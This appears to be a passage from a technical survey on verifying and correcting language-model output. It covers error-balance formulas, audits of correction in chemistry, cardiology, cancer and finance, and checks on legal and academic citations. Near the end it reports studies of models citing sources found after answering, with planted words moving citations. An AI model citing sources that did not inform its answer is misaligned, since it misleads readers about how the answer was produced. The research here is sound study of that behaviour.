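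In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people answers in which doubtful content was highlighted, removed or made vague, for example by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the AI more when it removed doubtful content or made it vague than when it highlighted it, and they did not rate the answers as worse. This is a fair argument for deletion, but human annotators had decided which facts were doubtful, and the researchers had corrected the vague sentences by hand. With a verifier like the one in the Leiden comparison, most of the hidden statements would have been supported, and readers could not have known. In earlier interviews for the study, most people wanted a small mark, "[..]", wherever the system had removed something.

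### Which repair suits which use

The choice depends on what the source contains, how good the verifier is and whether a person will read the text before anyone acts on it. The evidence above supports these starting points:

| Situation | Repair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The source contradicts a name, date or number and gives the right one | Rewrite, then check again | The sentence survives with the correct detail |
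| Exact wording matters, as in a contract or dosage instructions | Quote | A paraphrase may change the meaning |
| The source is silent and the detail is not essential | Delete, and leave a mark | There is nothing to quote or rewrite from |
| The doubtful claim is the main answer to the question | Search a wider source, or state that the answer is missing | Deletion would leave a text that no longer answers the question |
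| An editor, lawyer or doctor will review the text | Flag, and show the passage | An expert can dismiss false alarms |
| A system answers many similar questions without review | Delete with a conformal threshold | The operator can limit the average error rate |

One answer may need several of these methods. Huang gives the example of a document that states where something happened but not when. Giving the place and leaving out the date is more useful than refusing to answer the whole question.

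The verifier's precision matters too. At the precision of 0.40 in the Leiden comparison, automatic deletion removes three supported claims for every two unsupported ones. With such a verifier, flagging claims is safer than deleting them, provided someone has time to read the flags.

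## Measuring how many errors a checker removes and adds

A checker that edits text automatically can both remove and create errors, and the number of flags or edits does not show which it did more. In the Leiden comparison, for example, Mulakkayala and colleagues could not tell whether the edits to apparently clean answers damaged sound text or removed errors the annotators had missed. Finding out requires comparing the same claims before and after the edit. Four studies from the second half of 2026 made this comparison for chemistry, cardiology, cancer treatment and company finances.

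### The error balance

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (July 2026), Polat, Kurban and colleagues asked four language models about chemical compounds and materials. A fixed program, not a language model, extracted each formula or value from the answer and looked it up in a reference database such as PubChem. If the two differed, the model received the database's value and answered again. Among answers with a readable molecular formula, the share of wrong formulas fell from 22% to 4%.

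A simple balance explains this result. Let e₀ be the share of claims that are wrong before correction. The detection rate r_d is the share of those wrong claims that the checker flags, which is the verifier's recall. The repair success rate r_p is the share of flagged wrong claims that the repair puts right. A wrong claim becomes right only if both steps succeed, so:

error after correction = e₀ × (1 − r_d × r_p) + harm

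Harm is the share of all claims that were right until the checker flagged them by mistake and the edit made them wrong.

For molecular formulas, e₀ was 0.22, r_d was 0.82 and r_p was 0.97. At these rates, 220 of 1,000 formulas would be wrong. The checker would flag about 180 of these, and the repair would fix about 175. That would leave about 45 wrong formulas, or 4.5%, close to the 4% that Polat and colleagues observed.

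The calculation leaves out the errors that correction adds. Among 444 formulas, correction fixed 86 and broke 6. Those 6 are 1.4% of all the formulas, a noticeable part of a final error rate of about 4%.

Results differed between types of claim mostly because the checker detected some types of error more often than others. Repair succeeded for 80% to 97% of flagged errors, whatever the type. But the checker caught only 19% of the wrong formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), and the error rate for formation energies fell only from 31% to 24%.

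The fall from 22% to 4% covers only answers in which the program could find a formula. If an answer without a readable formula counts as a failure, the failure rate fell from about 37% to 25%. The improvement also came almost entirely from two open models. The error rate of one of them, Qwen3-235B, dropped from 46% to 1%, while Claude Sonnet 5's went from 10% to 8%, a change that could be due to chance.

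### How much harm false flags can do

The harm depends on the verifier's precision, P, and on the break rate, b, which is the share of wrongly flagged claims that the edit makes wrong. The correct flags make up e₀ × r_d of all claims. Since they are a fraction P of all flags, the false flags make up e₀ × r_d × (1 − P) ÷ P. Multiplying by b gives the harm:

harm = e₀ × r_d × b × (1 − P) ÷ P

Correction removes e₀ × r_d × r_p. It reduces the number of errors only if this is larger than the harm. Both expressions contain e₀ × r_d, which cancels out, so the condition is:

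b < r_p × P ÷ (1 − P)

The verifier in the Leiden comparison had a precision of 0.40, which puts the limit at about 0.67 × r_p. If repair works 97% of the time, correction removes more errors than it adds as long as the edits break fewer than 65% of the correct claims they touch. At a precision of 0.28, the limit is 0.39 × r_p, or 38% with the same repair rate. At a precision above 0.51, the limit with that repair rate is more than 100%, so correction cannot add more errors than it removes.

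The 0.28 comes from an experiment in which Polat and colleagues tried to catch more of the wrong formation energies. They added a second detector, which sampled several answers and flagged a value when the samples disagreed. Detection rose from 19% to about 94%. But the samples also varied when the original value was right, and for Claude Sonnet 5 the detector flagged 94% of the correct values. It also supplied no database value, and only 46% of the flagged answers became correct when the model tried again. If the repair rate is 46%, the limit on the break rate b falls to 18%. The error rate stayed flat or rose, so b was probably at least that high.

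The initial error rate still matters because, as calculated earlier, precision falls when errors are rarer. The condition also gives every error equal weight and leaves out correct information that an edit removes.

### Claims that were already right

When nearly all claims are correct, a checker has few errors to fix but can still add new ones. Models gave the wrong space group (a description of a crystal's symmetry) in about 6% of the cases where they named one. In the paired count, correction fixed 5 wrong space groups and made 7 correct ones wrong. On 35 physical constants, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had every value right before correction. Afterwards, Claude had one wrong and GPT-5.5 had two.

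All of that damage came from false flags on correct constants, partly because one reference value followed an older convention. When Polat and colleagues corrected that value, the harm to these two models disappeared. They found a larger mismatch with band gaps, which affect how well a material conducts electricity. The database held calculated values, which tend to be too low, while the models usually gave experimental ones. Of the 116 band gaps that a simple comparison flagged, 107 were correct. A checker that replaced those 107 with the database values would have made them less accurate.

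Self-correction without a source can worsen more answers than it improves, for the same reason. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested five models on materials science questions and found that self-correction improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In about 70% of the answers that went from right to wrong, the model had identified an error that did not exist. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, where the models had more correct answers to spoil, and by 1.1% on hard ones.

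Fixing a claim may also not improve the answer that the user wanted. Polat and colleagues set 52 tasks in which the final answer depended on a formula or an energy, such as calculating the mass of a compound. When the checker covered only the formulas and energies, 80% of final answers were correct, compared with 83% without the checker, a difference that could be due to chance. Most flags concerned incidental statements, and the second attempt made 8% of the correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose to 90% when the checker also calculated the final quantity and compared it with the model's answer.

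### An audit of cardiology answers

The chemistry checker could look up exact values, but most checkers compare prose with prose, so their mistakes are harder to count. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (November 2026) therefore checked every flag by hand in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They used 160 questions about four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. A hundred described a patient, and the other 60 asked for facts such as a threshold.

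GPT-5.4 answered from memory in six or seven sentences. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims and compared each with five passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the answer up to three times to fix any claims that GPT-4.1-mini marked as refuted. The researchers tried four search settings: large passages, small passages, small passages from only the relevant guideline, and small passages from only the relevant section of that guideline. They ran each setting three times, which gave 1,920 final answers.

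The verifier flagged 606 claims in the first round. The audit sorted them as follows:

- 284 contradicted the guidelines.
- 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the flag was a mistake.
- 50 were correct according to another source, and the guidelines did not contradict them.
- 37 followed a different version of a guideline.

Precision ranged from 44.7% to 50.6% across search settings and was highest when the search covered only the relevant section. These figures count only the first group as errors. Under the broader definition of hallucination as anything the source does not support, the last two groups would also count and overall precision would be 61%, with almost four in ten flags still false alarms.

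Many of the 606 flags were repeats, because the same claim could appear in several settings and runs. The flags covered 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were real errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of these errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

These recall figures could be too high or too low. The 59 errors include only those the verifier flagged at least once, so leaving out errors it always missed could make recall look too high. But each run seems to have started from a new draft, and counting errors absent from that draft as missed would make recall look too low. Some of the gain from three runs may therefore come from having three drafts, which would not help someone checking a single text.

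The audit also followed each distinct claim through correction:

| Outcome | Real errors | Correct claims flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ended correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to something defensible | 8 | 17 |
| Became wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between runs or settings | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

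The edits introduced errors into 15 of the 75 correct claims, so b was 20%. With an overall precision of 47% and a repair success rate of 64% (38 of 59), correction removes more errors than it adds if b is below about 57%. Correction therefore reduced the number of errors, though it also weakened 17 claims that needed no change.

Most of the harm came from the verifier flagging correct claims, a problem that a better rewriting model would not solve. The rewriting model was told to fix a claim that was already right, and often the easiest way to pass the verifier's check was to change it to something wrong or vague.

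The final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier refuted. The audit found that 27 of these claims were correct and 49 were errors. Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%) and had failed to fix another 26 that were in the original answers.

### Testing the claim of a tenfold reduction

Masimov and colleagues conclude that their system reduced hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 errors to 32 answers containing errors. This compares erroneous claims with erroneous answers. The number of erroneous claims fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold.

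Both numbers also leave out wrong claims that the verifier accepted. To estimate these, an internist with more than ten years' experience judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims, out of 300, that a second model had disputed. The internist found 3 of those 11 wrong, and 2 of the other 89. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives an estimated error rate of 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 452 errors among all 14,274 accepted claims (95 to 963).

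If these errors passed unchanged into the final answers, they belong in both the "before" and the "after" totals:

| Errors the verifier missed | Before correction | After correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| 95 | 379 | 144 | 62% |
| 452 | 736 | 501 | 32% |
| 963 | 1,247 | 1,012 | 19% |

On the central estimate, correction removed about a third of the errors. This figure is rough because the internist judged whether claims were clinically correct, which is slightly different from whether they agreed with the guidelines, and nobody else repeated the judgements. Even so, the verifier probably missed more errors than it caught.

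The same omission affects the other headline figure, that only 1.7% of final answers (32 of 1,920) contained a genuine error. If each of the 452 missed errors were in a different answer, about 24% of answers would contain one. The true share is lower if some answers contain several, but very unlikely to be near 1.7%.

The count of errors that correction introduced may also be too low. The 17 include only those the verifier still refuted at the end. Elsewhere, Masimov and colleagues mention 44 flags on claims that correction harmed, so some new errors may have passed the final check.

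The five missed errors were small slips, such as a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170, rather than inventions. The researchers say a program that compares numbers and the strength of recommendations would have caught four of them.

A second verifier could also help. GPT-5.4 judged the 606 flags and agreed with 383 of them, of which 234 were real errors. Acting only when both models agree would raise precision from 47% to 61% but miss 50 of the 284 real errors. Among accepted claims, those the two models disagreed on were wrong about twelve times as often as the rest, although there were only 11 of them.

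### Cancer guidelines and better precision

A similar system did better in a study from September 2026. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, used GPT-4o for every step and gave it guideline passages before it wrote the draft as well as during the check. Human evaluators judged the verdicts, the corrections and the final answers. The figures are percentages:

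| Questions | Precision | Recall | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used for tuning | 66 | 78 | 20 | 8 |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 100 | 47 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 real cases from a hospital tumour board | 85 | 46 | 50 | 7.5 |
| 65 on neurology | 86 | 52 | 7.7 | 3 |

Precision was much higher than in the cardiology study, so correction had fewer chances to do harm. It is hard to say why precision was higher, because the studies differ in their questions, models and rules for judging. The tumour board result is the most encouraging, because these were complex cases with no ready answer in the guidelines. One medically trained scientist, working under supervision, judged that 20 answers improved and 3 got worse.

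The main system detected 50%, 38%, 25% and 0% of hallucinations on the four sets. The rate of up to 80% reported in the paper's abstract comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the questions used for tuning. Vladika and colleagues use "hallucination" for a narrower group of errors that made up at most 2% of the facts, so each percentage is based on only a few cases.

Adding worked examples to the prompts raised recall from 44% to 78% but cut precision from 95% to 61%. They preferred the higher recall, reasoning that the rewriting step could dismiss false alarms. It usually did, and on three of the sets it made no wrongly flagged fact false. On the tumour board cases, 17% of wrongly flagged facts became false, close to the 20% in the cardiology audit. When the system ran on other models, the rate on the tuning questions ranged from 0% to 50%.

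The results for one of those models, OpenBioLLM 70B, show why counting claims is not enough. Its precision was 88%, it improved every real error that it flagged, and it made no correct fact false. Yet it made 10% of the answers worse and only 4% better. The damage probably happened in the system's last step, which rewrites the whole answer to include the corrected facts.

### Editing only when the expected gain is positive

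A checker whose rates of fixing and breaking claims are known can leave alone the answers that editing would probably make worse. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, built such a system for questions about company accounts. A common error in answers to these questions is to attach a real figure to the wrong year or company, and a verifier that only looks for the number in the source will miss this error.

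They list the facts that a complete answer must state correctly. Let m be the share of these that a draft misses or gets wrong, f the share of missed facts that repair recovers, and d the share of correct facts that it damages. Then:

expected gain = m × f − (1 − m) × d

This is the chemistry balance with fewer symbols. f combines detection and repair, and d combines false flags and the break rate. The gain is positive when m is greater than d ÷ (f + d).

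On FinRank, a set of questions about company filings, repairing every draft recovered 14.2% of missed facts and damaged 9.5% of correct ones. At these rates, repair removes more errors than it adds only when drafts miss more than 40% of the facts. On FinQA, which requires calculations, repair recovered 6.8% and damaged 8.1%, which raised the threshold to 54%.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if a model keeps correcting its answers, and its chances of fixing a wrong answer and breaking a right one stay the same each round, its accuracy approaches a fixed limit. In the notation above, the error rate approaches the same fraction, d ÷ (f + d), whether it started higher or lower. With the FinQA rates, repeated correction would eventually leave more than half of the facts wrong. Real rates are unlikely to stay constant for long, but the result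 explains why extra rounds can make a good draft worse.

The system that Guo and colleagues built, Calibrated Answer Repair (CAR), estimates m for each draft and edits only if the estimate is above the threshold. It also directs the model to a particular passage or calculation and limits the edit to a short addition or to replacing at most 20% of the draft. They compared it with a single general request to check and revise, and with versions of Chain-of-Verification and RARR that used the supplied documents. The last column is calculated from the two before it:

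| Method | Missed facts recovered | Correct facts damaged | Share missed at which repair breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| General check | 8.1% | 6.7% | 45% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 11.7% | 4.8% | 29% |
| RARR | 13.8% | 2.4% | 15% |
| CAR | 14.6% | 2.1% | 13% |

The methods differ more in how many errors they add than in how many they remove. The general check slightly lowered accuracy on FinQA with all three models tested, while CAR raised it by about 3 to 4 points.

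CAR gained more from limiting the size of its edits than from choosing which drafts to edit. With Mistral-24B on FinQA, the unedited drafts scored 70.2% and CAR scored 73.0%. CAR's score fell to 70.5% when it repaired every draft, and to 69.0%, below the unedited drafts, when it had no limit on edit size.

The threshold is only a rough guide. Based on the measured rates for Mistral-24B on FinQA, repairing every draft should do harm unless the drafts missed more than 57% of the facts, yet repairing them all produced a slight gain. The rates and the final scores measure somewhat different things, and CAR's estimates of m correlated only moderately with the true values (0.51, where 1 is perfect). The method also needs calibration questions with known answers, between 910 and 6,251 in these tests.

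### How to audit a checker

An operator can measure the same quantities on a sample of ordinary output. The cardiology study provides most of the procedure.

1. **Keep the records.** For a fixed batch of texts, save the draft, the claims, the evidence, the verdicts, every edit and the final text. Group repeated claims so that nobody has to judge the same one twice.
2. **Check the flags by hand.** A person who knows the subject decides whether each flagged claim is wrong, correct, missing from the source or based on another version of it. This gives the precision and shows whether the verifier or the source needs work.
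3. **Sample the accepted claims blind.** Draw them at random and hide the verdicts from the person who judges them. This gives an estimate of the missed errors, without which nobody can calculate recall.
4. **Count new errors.** Compare each edited claim with its original and record whether the edit fixed it, broke it or removed something useful. Then compare the whole texts, since a final rewrite can damage parts that no one flagged.
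5. **Repeat the run.** Use the same drafts each time, so that any differences come from the checker. In the cardiology study, checking and correcting one answer cost less than two cents, so the human judgements are the main expense.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 claims and the verifier flags 50. A specialist finds that 25 of the flagged claims are wrong. In a blind sample of 200 accepted claims, 4 are wrong, which suggests about 19 missed errors among the 950 accepted claims. The drafts therefore contained about 44 errors, and the verifier caught about 57% of them. If the edits fixed 20 errors and broke 5 correct claims, about 29 errors remain, and the error rate has fallen from 4.4% to 2.9%.

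The sample of accepted claims is the largest source of uncertainty in this calculation. Finding 4 errors in 200 claims is compatible with a true error rate of about 0.5% to 5%, or roughly 5 to 48 missed errors. The checker may therefore have halved the number of errors or cut it by only a fifth. A larger sample would narrow the range. If the checker flags few claims, reviewing more accepted claims is a better use of the specialist's time than reviewing more flagged ones.

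Sampling only the claims that look doubtful would miss confident errors and bias the result. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing the outputs into groups by the model's stated confidence, sampling at random within every group, and weighting each group by its size. The confidence figures don't have to be accurate for this to work. In a simulation with 200 labels, the typical error in estimating a model's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when the sample from each group was proportional to its size, and 4.6 points when every group supplied the same number.

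A language model can judge more claims than a person can, but its raw results need correcting. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing. Let c be the share of supported claims that the judge passes and w the share of unsupported claims that it passes, both measured on a hand-labelled sample:

share of claims supported = (share passed − w) ÷ (c − w)

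If c is 0.9, w is 0.3 and the judge passes 84% of the claims, the true share is 0.54 ÷ 0.6, or 90%. In one of their examples with these values of c and w, narrowing the 95% confidence interval to under 10 points took about 200 hand-labelled cases.

Those labels may be more useful for judging the output directly. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches for 56 pairings of a model and a judge on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Even under ideal conditions, using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the pairings, and it did not reduce the number at all on a test with images.

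## Checking citations and references

Readers usually assume that a cited document exists, that its reference details are correct and that it supports the sentence citing it. Some of these assumptions can be wrong while others hold, so a checker has to test each one separately.

### Three checks on one court case

In May 2025, a lawyer filed a brief in a federal court in Pennsylvania that cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2007). According to the brief, the court in that case had emphasised that anyone who sues over embarrassing statements must show exactly what the defamatory words were and where they came from. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, use the brief as an example of a real case cited for something it does not say. The three checks would go as follows:

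1. Does the case exist? The citation points to page 1123 in volume 916 of a series of law reports, the *Atlantic Reporter*. The checker looks this up in a database of court records and finds a case there.
2. Are the details right? The checker compares the name, court, year, page numbers and any quoted words with the record. The case at that page is indeed *Blackwell v. Eskin*.
3. Does the case support the claim? The checker searches the opinion for the relevant passage, and a verifier judges it like any other evidence. The opinion contains nothing about identifying the defamatory words, so the citation fails.

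Another citation in the study fails at the second step. It gives the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* with the reference 995 F.2d 348, which belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

The first step is the easiest to automate. In 2024 the nonprofit Free Law Project launched a service that does it (Lissner, 2024). A user can send in about fifty pages of text, and the service extracts the citations and looks them up in a database of nearly ten million.

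The third step takes the most work. A checker can confirm that a case supports a claim by finding one passage, but can reject the citation only after searching the whole opinion and finding no support. Without this step, a checker would miss many bad citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which included a real authority cited for a proposition it does not support.

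### Matching a reference to a record

For research papers, the first two checks use bibliographic databases. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes a careful way to do this. If the reference has a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), the program compares the title registered under it with the cited title. It does the same for identifiers from arXiv, a large archive of preprints. If neither identifier confirms the reference, the program searches two general indexes, Crossref and OpenAlex.

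A title that is at least 85% similar to the cited one counts as a match, and one between 50% and 85% as a partial match. If no title reaches 50%, the result is "not found" if every lookup worked and "not checked" if any failed, because a failed lookup is not evidence that the paper doesn't exist.

These rules came from a mistake. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The program had read the references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear, so it joined many DOIs to the text that followed them. In November, İlter read the same reference lists from the authors' source files and found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first audit had called phantoms.

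Nine of the 13 mixed real and invented details. One gave the correct arXiv identifier of a well-known paper, *Self-Refine*, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title, so looking up the identifier would seem to confirm the reference. Eight of the 13 had counted as partial matches, which are easy to dismiss as small slips. A search for similar titles with different authors flagged 67 references, only four of them invented. İlter had to review the doubtful entries by hand.

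### Invented cases in court filings

The tracker that Demir cites lists 1,264 matters from 2026, more than half of its total. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 confirmed and suspected UK cases by October.

Such counts depend on what the compiler includes. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally lists only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it omits filings that nobody challenged. Other trackers are looser. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that one included a Nebraska case in which the lawyer denied using AI and the court did not establish where the false citations came from.

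The rate of citation errors has not fallen steadily as models have improved. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that were invented or had the wrong case name was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.2% for the best GPT-4o release of 2024, and 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The later models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. Models have changed since then, and Turner (2026), in *Agent Skill*, writes that they now invent references much less often than they used to.

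Courts have responded mainly by punishing individuals and tightening the rules. In the Nebraska case, decided in December 2026, the state's supreme court struck out two fictitious citations and the arguments based on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. The court said lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. California now requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinations, and its state bar has proposed a duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that whoever signs a filing must vouch for its citations.

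Professional standing and warnings have not been enough to prevent these errors. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent, and two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). In a US case that Masnick describes in *ai hallucinations*, lawyers for a campaign group were caught citing fake cases, then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them.

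### Invented references in research papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives. Some real references always fail to match, so the researchers took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

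An audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 in biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it would miss any invented reference without one. Zhao and colleagues' estimate doesn't identify individual fakes, and it would be too high if matching errors had become more common for some other reason. Both studies show a steep rise. In the *Lancet* audit, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

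Existing safeguards stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. In bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals, they found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports invented references in nearly 300 papers that passed peer review at three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025.

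Organisers and archives have since become stricter. Before publishing its 2026 papers, ACL, one of those conferences, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers and issued a statement on rejecting such papers. In 2026 arXiv also moved to ban researchers who submit hallucinated references. These penalties make a false accusation serious. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented after checking by hand.

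### How well the tools work

Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 of the references by hand and found problems with the other 33, including wrong authors and DOIs as well as works they couldn't trace. The percentages here are calculated from their counts:

| Tool | Problem references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged | Precision |
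|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 47% |

Even with the most precise tool, only about half of the flagged references had problems, in a test where almost a third of all references did. A typical paper has far fewer problem references. In a list of 100 references with one fake, Hallucinator would flag about 39 of the 99 real ones at the rate in the table. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document, so the ranking of the tools is less certain than the finding that they raise many false alarms.

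Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors partly to badly extracted references and partly to gaps in the databases. HalluCiteChecker, for example, searches only local copies of three databases, which mainly cover computing and neighbouring fields, so real works from other fields will often be missing. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) explain in *HalluCiteChecker* that using local copies lets the tool work offline and check a paper in seconds on a laptop.

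Legal tools have the same difficulty with real cases that free databases lack. Liu and colleagues built a test named LePhantomCite from 1,000 excerpts of US appeal briefs written before 2022, half of which they altered to contain errors, and 300 statements by language models about what a case decided. These are the results on the 390 items they kept for testing:

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
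| GPT-5 without search | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 with legal and web search | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same search | 16.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and search | 76.1% | 62.8% |

CourtListener, the free database that the systems searched, had no result for 132 of the genuine citations. Gemini flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, partly because GPT-5 more often looked for the case elsewhere. Newer models may check even more carefully, but they can't read records that require a subscription. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, because the page numbers for many cases are available only in commercial databases.

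In October 2026, Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announced Mellea-LRC, an open-source tool that checks both whether a cited case exists and whether it supports the text. The tool uses an IBM framework in which programmers write rules for a model's output as ordinary code, and the model generates new output until it meets them. These rules can ensure that the tool's verdict has the right form, but not that the model has understood the court's opinion. The team tried the tool on 26 court filings that contained false citations, which took about eight minutes each. The announcement gives no error rates, so the tool can't yet be compared with the systems in the table.

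A model asked to replace a bad citation may choose another wrong one. Demir gave models passages from court opinions and had them choose which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) the cited case stood for. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir removed the right holding from the options, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six language models picked a holding anyway for 38% to 86% of these passages. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so for 30%. But Jev also chose "none" for 26% of the passages where the right holding was available, while the language models did this less than 8% of the time. In a court filing, wrongly choosing "none" is usually the less harmful error, because it leads to an extra search rather than a false citation.

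### Citations added after the answer

A system can also write an answer first and then look for sources to attach to it, as RARR does with its list of extracts. A source found this way may support the sentence without having been its basis. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct but "unfaithful", because it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

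The same thing can happen when a model has the documents in its prompt and cites them as it writes. It may state that Berlin is the capital of Germany based on its training, then cite a document that agrees. It may instead cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because the name appears there, and then the citation is also wrong. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation and report it for up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

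Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and better controls. In one example, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

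On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage in 145 of 1,123 cases (12.9%). On questions from RAGTruth, which use ordinary web pages, it moved in 2.9%. These rates are not comparable with the earlier 57%, because the first experiment used a much larger model and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared.

The control mattered most when the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model had cited that passage every time. With them, it cited the passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citation.

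One objection to the test is that the altered passage contains part of the claim, so citing it is partly reasonable. The result is better evidence that the model chooses citations by matching words than that it ignored the original article when it wrote the answer. Three search agents built on the same model and trained with rewards for correct answers moved their citations about as often as that model did, though the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about 7 percentage points.

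For many readers, it doesn't matter whether the model read a source before or after writing. Someone confirming when a museum opened needs a reliable page with the date, and a lawyer needs a case that supports the argument.

Whether the model used a cited source or found it after answering matters more when readers use citations to judge how the model produced the answer. A doctor may take a cited guideline as a sign that the model worked from the whole guideline, including its exceptions, when it answered from memory and then found one sentence that agreed. If a publisher retracts a study, an editor who searches for every answer that cites it will miss any that drew on the study but cite something else.

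## Running the check in a live service

Georgia Tech's citation checker took about eight minutes per court filing, which is acceptable for a document a lawyer spent days writing. A chatbot user will not wait that long, and the operator pays for every check.

### Counting the calls

Suppose that an answer contains ten claims and that two of them need rewriting. With one search and one verdict per claim, the checker needs:

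- 1 model call to split the answer
- 10 searches
- 10 model calls for the verdicts
- 2 model calls for the rewrites
- 2 more for verdicts on the rewritten claims

That is 15 model calls and 10 searches, on top of the call that wrote the answer. A system that rewrites the whole answer twice and checks it from the beginning each time needs 35 calls and 30 searches.

If a model call takes one second and a search takes half a second (invented figures), the first version takes 20 seconds when the steps run one after another. The ten searches can run at the same time, as can the verdicts and the rewrites, which cuts the wait to 4.5 seconds but doesn't change the bill. Repeated rounds can't overlap so easily because each starts from the text the last one produced, so the second version takes 9.5 seconds even with parallel calls within each round.

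Much of the cost comes from reading evidence. If checking a 150-word answer takes ten verdict calls, and each call includes five passages of 200 words, the verifier reads 10,000 words of evidence.

### How FastDC shortens the wait

*FastDC* speeds up checking by splitting it into two stages. While the model writes its answer, it also writes ten other answers to the same question. A score combines how unsure the model was of its words with how much the other answers differ in meaning. Only answers that score above a threshold go through the second stage, a correction step modelled on RARR's. The reader receives the rest unchanged.

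The extra answers often begin with the same words. For as long as they do, FastDC computes the next-word probabilities once and draws a word separately for each answer. It also stops writing extra answers when they can no longer affect the decision. The score is:

score = A × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) ÷ 10

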